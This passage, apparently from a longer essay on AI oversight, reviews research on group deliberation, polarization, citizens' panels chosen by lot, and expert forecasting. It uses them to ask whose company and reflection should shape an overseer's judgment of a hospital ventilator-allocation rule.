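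Someone who had heard neither talk and stayed at 0 would have an error of 0.25. The credulous group with one source has a larger error than that, but believes its error is only 0.125. The error grows with the size of the group, since two credulous people who heard the same talk would have an error of 0.22. Varied sources help everybody, but they help the credulous group much more, and this is Glaeser and Sunstein's general argument for mixing people with different backgrounds.

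Administrators in one region probably share many sources, since they read the same circulars and go to the same conferences. Hugh could ask each of them where a claim came from, and count it once if they all name the same source. The model is less help with the moral part of his question, because it measures error against a true value, and a moral question may not have one. Even then, a person who hears the same reason from four colleagues could easily give it too much weight.

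### Two towns in Colorado

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 citizens of Colorado to test how like-minded people affect one another's opinions. Some came from Boulder, a liberal town, and the others from Colorado Springs, a conservative one. Each group was made up of people from the same town and discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples and an international agreement on climate change. The Boulder groups moved to the left on all three subjects and the Colorado Springs groups moved to the right. Opinions within the groups also became more uniform.

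Glaeser and Sunstein think that these people behaved like their Credulous Bayesians. The participants had been exposed to much the same influences for most of their lives, affirmative action and civil unions had received a great deal of public attention, and few of them knew anything technical about the climate. They told one another very little that was new, yet they grew more extreme. That explanation is plausible, but social comparison would produce the same result, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

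A change in a group's average also can't show whether anyone reconsidered. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) contrasts two kinds of discussion. In one, everyone moves toward the average by the same proportion, so the most supportive member is still the most supportive. In the other, some skeptics become supporters and some supporters become skeptics. Both can leave the same overall distribution of opinion, but the first looks like social conformity, while the second suggests that people responded to arguments. To learn which had happened to Hugh, an organizer would need every member's rating before and after the discussion, not only the group's average.

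The Colorado groups had no moderator, no rules for discussion and no balanced briefing. Later experiments in Finland added all three.

### Finnish groups with a moderator

*Disagreement and Deliberation* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2021) compares three Finnish experiments in public deliberation. The second, held in spring 2012, comes closest to a fair test of like-minded groups. The researchers surveyed 12,000 adults in the Turku region about immigration and combined 14 questions into a scale from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive). They left out people near the middle and invited volunteers from the two sides, and 207 people took part. Within each side, the researchers randomly assigned participants to either like-minded groups or mixed groups of eight, with four people from each side.

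Everyone attended for one day, which began with a short quiz followed by a briefing on basic facts. The organizers left contested subjects such as crime and unemployment out of the briefing. The groups then talked for about four hours, including lunch. A trained moderator read out rules about justifying one's opinions and respecting those of others, and stepped in only if somebody dominated or withdrew.

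Restrictive people grouped with each other became more permissive, by 0.67 points on average, whereas polarization would have made them more restrictive. Three weeks later they had moved 1.1 points from where they started. Restrictive people in mixed groups moved much further, by about 1.8 points, from 4.33 to 6.12. Permissive people did not change in mixed groups. Among themselves they polarized, becoming slightly more permissive, though the change was barely significant. It came from the moderates among them, and only from people who had learned little during the day.

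The share of correct answers on immigration rose from 43 to 63 percent, with no meaningful difference between like-minded and mixed groups. This suggests that like-minded peers don't stop people from absorbing a good briefing. But because the briefing had covered the questions on which people improved, the result is little evidence of what people learn from one another.

The main result looks weaker against the control group, whose members only filled in questionnaires. Restrictive people in that group still became more permissive by 0.49 points, so the like-minded restrictive groups moved just 0.18 points further than they did, at least by the end of the day. Permissive people in the control group became more restrictive by 0.51 points, and compared with them, the like-minded permissive groups polarized by more than half a point. The experiment is good evidence that structured discussion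 among peers need not drive people toward the extreme, but rather weak evidence that it makes them moderate.

There are other reasons for caution. Many people who had agreed to come didn't, especially those with restrictive views, and those who came held milder views than those who stayed away. The participants were strangers, and nobody told them that everyone in their group agreed, so they had little chance to feel they were on the same team. Some may also have given tolerant answers because intolerant ones seemed unacceptable at a university. The researchers doubt this explains everything, since the questionnaires were anonymous and the restrictive groups' views kept shifting after they went home.

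### Whether the rules made the difference

Every group in the immigration experiment had a moderator and rules, so the experiment couldn't show whether these had prevented polarization. Another Finnish experiment, from 2014, tested this. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 187 Finnish speakers who discussed the position of Swedish, an official language of Finland that a small minority speaks. All of them met in like-minded groups for two hours, some in person and some by video. A moderator enforced rules in half of the groups and sat by without steering the discussion in the others.

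Opinions became more extreme by 0.31 points on a 14-point scale without rules, and less extreme by 0.16 points with them. This difference was statistically significant, although some of the smaller comparisons were not. An English-language article on the experiment, *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), draws the same conclusion.

Both halves received the same neutral information beforehand, so a balanced briefing was not enough by itself. The rules told people to give reasons, to remember that others in society disagree, and to try to see the matter from different sides. They probably helped because a group that follows them has to raise some of the objections that absent opponents would have made. Hugh and the administrators could do this too, but only with objections that one of them can think of.

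These effects are small. A shift of 0.31 on a 14-point scale is about 0.02 on Hugh's scale from 0 to 1, and the 1.8-point shift in the mixed immigration groups is about 0.13. We shouldn't expect ratings of a ventilator rule to move by the same fractions, but Hugh's ratings of the rule and the lottery are only 0.05 apart. On these figures, one evening of unmoderated discussion with like-minded peers would rarely change which one he rates higher, but an evening in a mixed group might.

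### What people do once they are alone again

The most recent experiment studied decisions about money rather than opinions. Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, recruited 216 people in Karlsruhe, Germany, most of them students, and gave each person ten points worth half a euro apiece. Participants chose how many to keep and how many to give to a local refugee aid organization. They decided alone, then in groups of three after an anonymous online chat, and then alone again. Some groups were made up only of people who had been selfish in the first round, some only of people who had been generous, and the rest were mixed.

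Selfish people in like-minded groups kept an average of 9.04 points when they first decided alone. They kept 7.19 when they decided as a group, which is the opposite of polarization. When they decided alone again, they kept 8.58, which was not significantly different from their first average. Selfish people in mixed groups showed the same pattern, keeping 8.81, then 6.52, then 8.45. Like-minded generous groups hardly changed. *Deliberation and Polarization*, a 2026 preprint on the experiment, describes deliberation as a temporary influence that encourages fairness without lasting changes in attitude.

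The chats suggest why it didn't last. They took about five minutes on average, and arguments about fairness came up more often than arguments for keeping more or for keeping less. Some selfish members hid what they had done in the first round. People seem to have proposed what they thought a decent group should do, then gone back to their own preferences when nobody was watching. If they had been persuaded, more of the change would presumably have lasted into the third round.

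The third round matters most for Hugh. If he gives his rating while the administrators are still in the room, it may resemble the group's decision in the second round. He would do better to give it privately, perhaps the next morning, so that a shift that depended on their presence, whether toward fairness or toward an extreme, would have time to fade. Some shifts last, as the restrictive Finns' did, but they had talked for hours rather than five minutes.

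### Strangers or friends

The experiments' results differ partly because people were given different tasks. The Colorado groups talked freely about national politics and polarized. The Finnish language groups without rules also polarized, but more mildly. The groups with moderators and rules mostly didn't polarize, and in Karlsruhe everyone could draw on a simple norm of fairness from the start. According to *Deliberative Distortions*, deliberative polls, which bring together a varied random sample and give it balanced materials, moderate people's views slightly, if anything.

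A more important difference for an overseer who picks his own peers is that the Finnish and German researchers assembled strangers, while Hugh's administrators share his profession, work in his region and have probably met him many times. Sunstein reports that people shift more when they find the others friendly and similar to themselves, and when they see the group as having a shared identity. People also dissent less often in groups whose members like each other. Hugh's trust in his peers would make him as willing to accept their mistakes as their corrections.

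Friends also meet more than once, and Sunstein suggests that regular meetings should produce repeated shifts, until members hold positions more extreme than anyone held at the start. He knew of no study that had tested this conjecture, but it is still worrying for a chain of delegates, in which Hugh could choose the administrators every evening.

Reassuring results from moderated groups of strangers therefore don't carry over to an evening among colleagues. Hugh could make his evening more like those experiments. Since Arthur only has to predict the discussion, the administrators could be strangers from the other end of the country, and a moderator and a set of rules would be easy to add. These arrangements are harder, but still feasible, if real people have to do the reflecting to provide training examples.

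A better remedy is to choose peers for their values without asking what they think of the rule. Hugh is nearly undecided between the rule and the lottery. People who weigh a young patient's missed years and an old patient's claim to equal treatment roughly as he does should also be nearly undecided, and a good number of them should disagree with him. If all three administrators favor the rule, that suggests somebody selected them for their conclusion. A group that shares his values but is divided about the rule would keep most of what makes peers useful, which is that he could recognize their corrections as his own, and its arguments would be less one-sided.

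### Meeting apart before mixing

Structured discussion among people who already agree is called enclave deliberation. Its defenders are mainly concerned with people whom others tend to ignore, which is a separate concern from protecting the overseer's values. Sunstein, who did much to publicize the dangers of enclaves, concedes that members of mixed groups give the least weight to people of low status. Depending on the time and place, these have included women, African Americans and people with less education. If such people speak only in mixed groups, their arguments may never be developed.

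In 2009, the political scientist Christopher Karpowitz, the communication professor Chad Raphael and the law professor Allen Hammond made the fullest case for enclaves of this kind. As Grönlund and colleagues summarize the argument, people without much power can find it easier to work out their needs and interests among others in the same position, and can then make themselves heard in a wider debate. Karpowitz and his co-authors also studied members of marginalized groups who took part in a consensus conference, a structured form of public deliberation. These participants gained knowledge and confidence, and their opinions did not polarize.

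This defense of enclaves applies to people who might otherwise be too hesitant to contradict Hugh. A nurse who doubts the rule may think of one objection when she faces a senior administrator, and of several after an hour with other nurses. In the earlier count, five new objections turned seven to one into seven to six. If shyness kept three of them back, the count would be seven to three, and Hugh would wrongly conclude that he had heard the other side. The defense doesn't support an enclave for Hugh himself, because he runs part of a hospital and the administrators' arguments are unlikely to go unheard. An enclave of people like him would also make the result less legitimate, since the interests of everybody else affected by the rule may be missing from the discussion.

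Karpowitz and his co-authors favor having disadvantaged groups deliberate in their own enclaves before joining the wider public. Lindell and colleagues likewise recommend enclaves only as part of a larger process in which differing opinions meet. In Hugh's case, the nurses could meet without him for an evening, with a moderator, and then send one or two of them to join his discussion. This keeps the benefit of the enclave and exposes its conclusions to people who don't share them.

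If Hugh prepared in the same way, by seeing the administrators before he met anyone who disagrees, he would arrive with his reasons in order, but he would also have had time to become attached to them. Sunstein notes that people who have thought a great deal about a question are the least likely to shift, and that familiar, long-debated issues do not depolarize easily. In principle the order shouldn't matter, since Hugh would hear the same seven arguments and six objections either way. None of the three Finnish experiments moved people from a like-minded group to a mixed one, so they can't show how much the order matters in practice. Until someone tests it, the safer order for Hugh is to hear the objections while his rating is still at 0.60, and to talk them over with his peers afterward.

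## Random samples of the public and the claim to legitimacy

If a lottery picks Hugh's companions, he can't select people for agreeing with him, even by accident. In this version of the example, he spends the evening with the dozen adults from the hospital's district. They form a small mini-public, a body of citizens chosen largely by lot to study and discuss an issue. Supporters of mini-publics argue that, besides adding variety, a panel resembling the public gives a decision a standing with the public that three administrators never could. They developed this argument for panels of real people, and it is much less clear that it holds for a panel that exists only in Arthur's predictions.

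### How organizers draw a panel

The lottery, which political theorists call sortition, comes late in the process. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav et al., 2025) describes how organizers first send out thousands of invitations, and an algorithm then draws the panel at random, within quotas, from the volunteers who accept. For a panel of 100 in Wisconsin, the quotas might require 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans, 12 to 20 undecided voters, and 30 to 36 people with a college degree.

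Quotas correct for uneven volunteering by giving volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 400 people volunteer for 100 seats, and 240 of them have degrees, although only a third of the district's adults do. To match the district, the organizers draw 33 graduates and 67 others. A graduate then has a 14 percent chance of a seat, and a volunteer without a degree has a 42 percent chance. The panel ends up with the right number of people without degrees, but they all answered the invitation, and they may differ from those who did not respond.

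Random samples can lose most of their members during recruitment. In *Experimental Methods*, Grönlund and Herne give the figures for the Finnish immigration experiment. About 25 percent of the 12,000 people in the first mailing replied. The researchers invited 2,601 of them to take part, and 805 volunteered. They then offered places to 366, and 207 came, although each participant received 90 euros. Multiplying the rates of reply, volunteering and attendance gives about 4 percent as the share of people willing to go through all the steps.

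People also drop out after the lottery. In data from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, Assos and colleagues found higher dropout rates among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with the least education and people without permanent housing. Organizers have to choose alternates before they know who will be missing.

None of this has to affect a panel that Arthur only predicts, because it could include people who would have ignored the invitation. However, most of the evidence about how citizens deliberate comes from those who took part, so Arthur's predictions would probably be least reliable for the people real panels miss.

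### What chance alone gives

Even if everyone accepted the invitation, a small panel would often include no one from a small minority. If 5 percent of the district belongs to a minority, the chance that a random panel of n people has no member of it is 0.95 to the power n. That is 54 percent for Hugh's panel of twelve and about 0.6 percent for a panel of 100. A panel needs 59 people to bring the chance below 5 percent. A lone member of a minority may also find it hard to speak up, and a panel of twelve has only a 12 percent chance of including at least two.

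Chance can also give a group too many seats. The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends choosing legislators by lottery. In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (2012), she considers the worry that a lottery might put white supremacists in power. Even if they were a quarter of the population, they would win a majority in a random assembly of 50 only about 0.004 percent of the time. For a panel of twelve, the same calculation gives 1.4 percent, which is several hundred times as high.

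Organizers choose very different panel sizes. According to Grönlund and Herne, citizens' juries have 12 to 26 members, citizens' assemblies 50 to 160, and deliberative polls 100 to 500. A bigger panel would not entirely solve Hugh's problem, because large panels usually do much of their talking in small groups. A panel of 500 would almost certainly include members of the 5 percent minority, but Hugh would spend most of his time with the dozen people at his table.

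### Different people with the same opinion

Quotas on age and education don't guarantee a spread of opinions, because people of different ages and education can agree. Suppose 80 percent of the district favors the age rule, with the same share in every age group and at every level of education. The chance that all twelve panelists favor it is then about 7 percent, with or without the quotas. Smaller groups are much more likely to be all on one side. In the same district, 52 percent of groups of three would be, and 25 percent would be even if the district were evenly divided.

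A small group can lack opposing views even when researchers try to include them. For *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT recruited 1,173 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They formed 391 groups of three, and each group discussed one of three policies by text. The researchers asked for everyone's opinion first and tried to give each group at least one supporter and one opponent, but on two of the policies they ran short of people on one side. Opposing views were missing from 16.8 percent of the groups discussing police use of live facial recognition and 52.8 percent of those discussing an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

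The one-sided groups had poorer discussions, judging by a language model's scores for qualities such as how good people's reasons were and how much they respected counterarguments. This is only suggestive, since the researchers hadn't assigned groups to be one-sided. The experiment instead tested the effect of having some participants spend seven minutes before the discussion with a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might think. This preparation improved the discussion where members disagreed but made no detectable difference where they didn't. It therefore doesn't seem to replace having someone in the group who disagrees.

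Organizers can set a quota on opinion directly. Many already set one for political opinion, but party membership may be only weakly related to views on ventilators. Asking each volunteer about the age rule and reserving seats for both sides would suit Hugh's purposes better than a political quota or a bare lottery, and it would add only one question to the form.

A bolder step is to give unusual perspectives more seats than their share of the population would give them. Landemore raises this as an objection to her own case for lotteries, which relies on a theorem that varied groups of problem solvers can outperform groups of the best individuals. If variety is so valuable, a plain lottery is not the best way to get it. She answers that nobody can know which perspectives a legislature will need over several years, and that adding economists, for example, might leave it short of people who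 understand poverty. But she concedes that oversampling would generally make sense if the question were known in advance. She cites a 2001 deliberative poll in Australia about the future of Aboriginal people, who were less than 3 percent of the population. The organizers gave them extra places so that there would be enough of them to be heard.

Hugh's question is known in advance, so her concession applies to him. But the panel no longer resembles the public. Suppose 5 percent of the district would rate the age rule 0.2 and everyone else would rate it 0.6, for an average of 0.58. If that minority gets three of the twelve seats, the panel's average is 0.50. The lottery's rating is 0.55, so the panel on average prefers the lottery even though the district on average prefers the age rule. Organizers could correct the average by giving the three members less weight, but this wouldn't undo their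 influence on the other nine during the discussion.

Hugh alone gives the rating, so there are no ratings to average. He gains arguments he would probably have missed, but he can no longer say he consulted a cross-section of the district. Whether this is a good trade depends on how valuable the cross-section was, and most of the evidence about that comes from larger panels.

### America in One Room

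The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample, bring the participants together to discuss the issues, and then survey them again, without asking for a joint decision. Because the second survey records what each person privately thinks, deliberative polls are more relevant to Hugh than citizens' juries, which try to reach agreement.

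The best-known American example took place over a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* on the 526 registered voters who came and a control group of 844 who only answered the questionnaires. The participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 and never voted by show of hands. They received a briefing, checked by experts with opposing views, that gave arguments for and against each proposal. They talked in groups of about 13, each with a moderator trained not to reveal personal views, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another.

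The two parties were sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals at the start. By the end they had moved closer on 22 of these, while the control group had hardly changed. The table gives average ratings for three of the proposals whose ratings changed most.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | 3.3, 2.4 | 7.9, 5.3 |
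| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.8, 3.5 | 2.7, 1.4 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2, 8.6 | 4.2, 6.2 |

On Hugh's scale, the Republicans' shift on immigration would be about 0.26 and the Democrats' shift on the savings bond about 0.33. Both are well above the change of little more than 0.05 that is enough to alter what Arthur does. Opinions on most proposals shifted less, and a hospital administrator has probably thought more about ventilators than most voters had about savings bonds.

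The researchers call the result depolarization, meaning that the parties moved closer together or ended on the same side. That doesn't rule out group polarization in the sample as a whole. If we count the two parties equally and leave out independents, the average rating of the trade agreement rose from 5.7 to 7.4, and that of the savings bond fell from 4.8 to 2.4. Both averages moved well away from the midpoint, on the side where they started. A random sample with a balanced briefing can therefore still move a long way in one direction. The shift is less worrying than it would be among Hugh's administrators, because people on both sides had a chance to object, but he shouldn't expect a random panel to keep him near the middle.

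*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of both groups ten months later. By then the participants' views had moved most of the way back and differed little from the control group's. But the groups differed in how they intended to vote. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among the participants and by 4 points in the control group. The researchers think the weekend had made people more engaged with politics, which affected whether and how they voted long after their views on particular policies had drifted back.

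They also argue that the drift doesn't matter for consulting the public, because the purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterward, memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news. This defense is reasonable if the shift came from arguments that people later forgot, but weaker if it came from spending a weekend among agreeable strangers. Arthur could separate the two possibilities in Hugh's case by predicting how Hugh would rate the rule ten months later, after rereading a summary of the arguments. If the predicted rating still returns to 0.6, the panel's company probably affected Hugh more than its arguments did.

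### The briefing and the moderator

Organizers decide what goes into the briefing, which gives them a great deal of influence even when everything in it is true. In a 2026 newspaper column, *Can deliberation save democracy?*, Vince Bzdek describes some of the facts that moved people in Dallas. Many Republicans who had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and committed crimes learned that they pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. Democrats learned what the savings bonds would cost. For Hugh's panel, a briefing that stressed how many years of life a young patient stands to lose would favor the age rule, while one that reported how often the two patients would be less than five years apart would favor the lottery.

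Some evidence counts against the suspicion that organizers simply steer people to the answer they want. The Dallas participants moved left on immigration but right on economic questions, so the materials had no uniform political slant. Fishkin and colleagues add that in earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who received only the information changed their minds little or not at all. A slanted briefing could still do harm by determining which arguments the discussion starts from.

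More than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. This rules out obvious bias, but not bias that people fail to notice, such as when a moderator lets one argument run on and hurries the next.

A more basic limitation is that the control group received nothing. The experiment shows the effect of the whole package, but not how much of the change came from the briefing, the experts, the moderators or the other participants. Hugh's question is about the other participants. Answering it would require comparing a random panel with a group chosen another way that had the same briefing and moderator.

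Newer polls have the same format. In June 2025, a sample of 175 registered Pennsylvania voters met in Philadelphia for four days, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*. Good Good Good's *This study put 200 voters together for days on end* reports that support for free tuition at public colleges fell from about 60 to 46 percent, and support for stricter voter identification rose from 68 to 73 percent. In a group of that size, five points is about nine people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) pointed out that the event was far more controlled than anything most voters regularly encounter. That is a serious objection if the aim is to change how a country talks about politics, but less of a problem for Hugh, whose reflection is supposed to take place under better conditions than ordinary life provides.

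### Public input on AI models

AI companies have also begun to consult the public. An early example was Collective Constitutional AI in 2023, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. The participants voted online and did not discuss the principles in groups, so the exercise measured opinions more than considered judgments.

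Later projects have added discussion. Meta held a series of "community forums" with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, and *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one about AI. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a larger collaboration that also included Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States considered how AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, should be used. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute, the Stanford lab's parent body, the lab has since announced a forum for 2026 with more companies. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on government policy, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's law on automated decisions.

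These projects gather views on what rules should govern a model or a whole kind of product, while Hugh's panel would help him judge one proposed action. But the companies, much like Hugh, listen to the public and then decide for themselves. Both can adopt only the recommendations they already liked and still advertise that they consulted the public.

### Two senses of legitimacy

A decision has legitimacy in fact if people accept it, and legitimacy in principle if it deserves their acceptance. It can have one without the other. Patients might accept the age rule only because nobody had told them about it, or reject a fair rule because a newspaper had described it as abandoning old people.

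*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) urges researchers to build AI systems that help large numbers of people deliberate, and it connects deliberation with both senses of legitimacy. It cites research suggesting that people are more willing to accept even unfavorable outcomes when they believe the process was fair and inclusive. It also draws on a philosophical tradition in which free and equal citizens owe one another reasons for the rules they impose, so counting preferences is not enough. A panel could make the process look fair to outsiders, and it could also force Hugh to give reasons to people unlike himself.

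The argument that a representative panel makes a decision legitimate in principle has roughly four steps:

1. People who must live under a rule are entitled to have their views count when someone makes it.
2. They can't all study the rule and discuss it at length.
3. A panel chosen by lot, with balanced information and enough time, reaches about the same conclusion as the whole public would.
4. A decision that follows the panel's conclusion therefore gives everybody's views their due.

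Almost everyone agrees that people have some claim to be counted, but it is often unclear which people. The organizers in Dallas recruited only registered voters, so their sample included no undocumented immigrants, although many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances. If Hugh's lottery used the electoral roll, it would also leave out noncitizens who depend on his hospital.

The claim that a panel would conclude what the public would conclude is partly testable, and the results are not very encouraging for small panels. The Canadian and London panels reached nearly opposite views on whether the young should come first, though their questions and countries differed, so each may still have matched its own public. To find out whether panels do, organizers would have to run several on the same question in the same place and see whether they agree. Without such a test, Hugh can't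 know whether the district would reach the same conclusions as his dozen panelists.

The last step has two weaknesses. It assumes that the decision follows the panel, but Hugh is free not to follow it. It also assumes that matching people's views is as good as consulting them. If a man takes his neighbor's car without asking, the fact that she would have said yes is some excuse, but she can still complain that he didn't ask. A real panel only partly answers this complaint, since it asks a few people and not everybody. But everybody on the list had some chance of an invitation, the panelists could say what they liked, and anyone who distrusted the outcome could question them.

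### A panel that never met

When Arthur predicts an evening with the panel, even this partial answer no longer applies. Nobody is invited, so being "selected" gives a person no chance to influence the rule, unlike in a lottery among real people. Members of a real panel may also surprise its organizers, but Arthur's panel can say only what Arthur predicts. If the prediction is wrong, the people it misrepresents have no way of finding out.

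They haven't consented either. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose that mini-publics should give or refuse consent on behalf of everyone whose personal data a company wants to use, because individuals faced with endless notices can't make an informed choice. This stretches the ordinary idea of consent considerably, since most of the people concerned never say yes. But real people would still hear from the different parties, discuss the request and set conditions. The paper notes that European data law requires consent to be free, specific, informed and given by a clear act. It adds, from a World Economic Forum report, that people should be able to withdraw consent. An imagined panel performs no act that could count as giving consent, so it has none to withdraw.

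The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to John Rawls, who argued that principles of justice are the ones people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, so it can't bind anyone as a promise does. But he allowed that asking what people would agree to can draw attention to reasons for thinking an arrangement fair, though those reasons then have to justify the arrangement on their own.

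This suggests that the best defense of the imagined panel is that it can show what the public could accept, though not that the public has accepted anything. Suppose Arthur predicts that nearly every panelist, including the younger ones, would object to a rule that separates a 71-year-old from a 72-year-old. Hugh then has good reason to think that he could not justify the rule to the people it governs. If Arthur instead predicts that the older panelists would grudgingly agree that the rule is fair, Hugh has some evidence that he could justify it. In both cases the imagined panel helps by revealing reasons that might persuade real people, but only as far as Arthur's prediction is accurate.

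The reply is strongest when nobody can be asked. A doctor who treats an unconscious patient relies on what the patient would want, and we don't usually blame her for it. Similarly, Arthur may have to make thousands of small decisions a day, too many for any panel. But the age rule is a standing policy, so the hospital has time to consult people about it, and organizers in Canada and London have shown that a few dozen citizens can discuss such questions in a few meetings. When people can be consulted this readily, saying "they would have agreed" seems more like an excuse, as it did when the man took the car.

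An imagined panel does even less to make people actually accept a decision as legitimate. The research that Enríquez and colleagues cite concerns people who believed that a process was fair and inclusive. Residents who learned that an AI had predicted the opinions of twelve people like them might find this insulting as easily as reassuring. Hugh could improve his chances by publishing the objections that Arthur predicted, with his answers, and inviting residents to say what was missing. He would then be consulting the actual public, having used the imagined panel to prepare.

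### Whose judgment it is

A random panel does fairly well under the earlier definition of fidelity, under which Hugh's rating should be much the same whichever acceptable group he meets. He can agree to the lottery before knowing whom it will pick, and Arthur can predict how his evening would go with one random panel of twelve after another. But the argument from legitimacy works best if Hugh follows the panel because it speaks for the district, and his considered judgment is supposed to be his own.

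Suppose the panelists' average rating is 0.40 after the discussion. If their reasons persuade Hugh to lower his own rating from 0.6 to 0.45, there is no conflict. If they don't persuade him, he can stay at 0.6, but then the panel adds little legitimacy to the decision beyond the fact that he listened and can explain why he disagreed. Or he can write down 0.40 out of respect for the public, in which case Arthur is in effect following a vote.

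Hugh may sincerely believe that a public hospital should do what the public would want after careful thought. Deferring to the panel would then express his own values, but he would want an accurate estimate of the district's opinion, and a dozen people can't provide one. If residents' ratings typically differ from the average by 0.25, the average of a random twelve will typically be off by about 0.07, which is more than the gap between the age rule and the lottery. What Arthur does would often depend on which twelve residents happened to be chosen. With 500 people, the typical error is about 0.01, before allowing for any bias in who volunteers.

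Hugh could get both benefits by using two separate groups. A deliberative poll of several hundred real residents could serve as evidence of what informed members of the public concluded and how divided they were, and he would decide how much weight to give it. A smaller group, with seats reserved for people on each side of the question, could then deliberate with him and test his reasons, without claiming to represent anybody.

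## Experts on facts and experts on morals

A dozen residents can tell Hugh what they would find fair, but they probably don't know how well the hospital predicts who will survive. In this version of the example, he spends the evening with the intensive-care physician, the statistician who studies survival forecasts, and the medical ethicist. The physician and the statistician can help because they know relevant facts that Hugh doesn't. To be an expert on the age rule, the ethicist would have to judge moral questions better than he does. The evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that the other two know more facts, although people often call all three experts in the same sense.

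### What each expert could tell Hugh

The age rule applies only when two patients have equal prospects, so Hugh needs to know how often that happens. Suppose the hospital sorts patients by predicted survival into bands of equal size and treats patients in the same band as equal. Two patients picked at random would tie one time in ten if there were ten bands, and one time in three if there were three. If the statistician says the forecasts are too rough to support more than three bands, the age rule will apply in over three times as many cases as Hugh may have assumed.

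Hugh has good reason to believe her because other people can check what she says. If her method gives each of a hundred patients a 70 percent chance of survival, about seventy of them should leave the hospital alive, and the hospital will know within weeks or months how many did.

Survival data won't settle how much age should matter. The ethicist may have thought about that question for twenty years, but she has no track record like the statistician's, because nobody has a list of correct answers to check hers against.

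Some factual questions are nearly as hard to check, especially those about the distant future. The largest attempt to have experts argue about such questions changed very few minds.

### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were specialists in these subjects, and the rest were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made their first forecasts in private, then discussed them in teams on an online platform. The organizers paid prizes to people whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful. They also set aside money to reward accurate forecasts on questions that would be settled by 2024 or 2030.

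Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. The largest disagreement was about AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives the figures in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6 percent to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 percent to 0.38 percent. The experts' final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. An overseer who rejected anything with more than a 1 percent chance of disaster would therefore refuse approval if they used the experts' figure but grant it if they used the superforecasters'.

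Even the experts' move may not have been due to persuasion. Karger notes that news about AI safety could have reassured them, and that more experts than superforecasters dropped out.

Perfectly rational people who shared their evidence for that long should have moved closer together. Karger and colleagues suggest that the participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when a wrong forecast would not embarrass them soon. In keeping with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term. More time might not have helped, since a later eight-week project with 22 people from the two extremes of the AI debate also produced little agreement.

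The tournament isn't a close match for Hugh's evening, because its participants had positions to defend, whereas Hugh is almost undecided and would presumably change his mind more easily. Still, it suggests that he can't simply let the experts talk until they agree and then adopt their conclusion.

### Scoring the forecasts

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions have been settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the scores. Four of the questions concerned progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

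| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by much more, but the specialists did worse on climate technology. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

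So in both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did, and they happened to be right about AI and wrong about climate technology. Perhaps people who enter a field tend to be optimistic about what it can do. If so, the AI experts' better scores owe less to their knowledge than it appears from the table. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, though individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule of always predicting no change.

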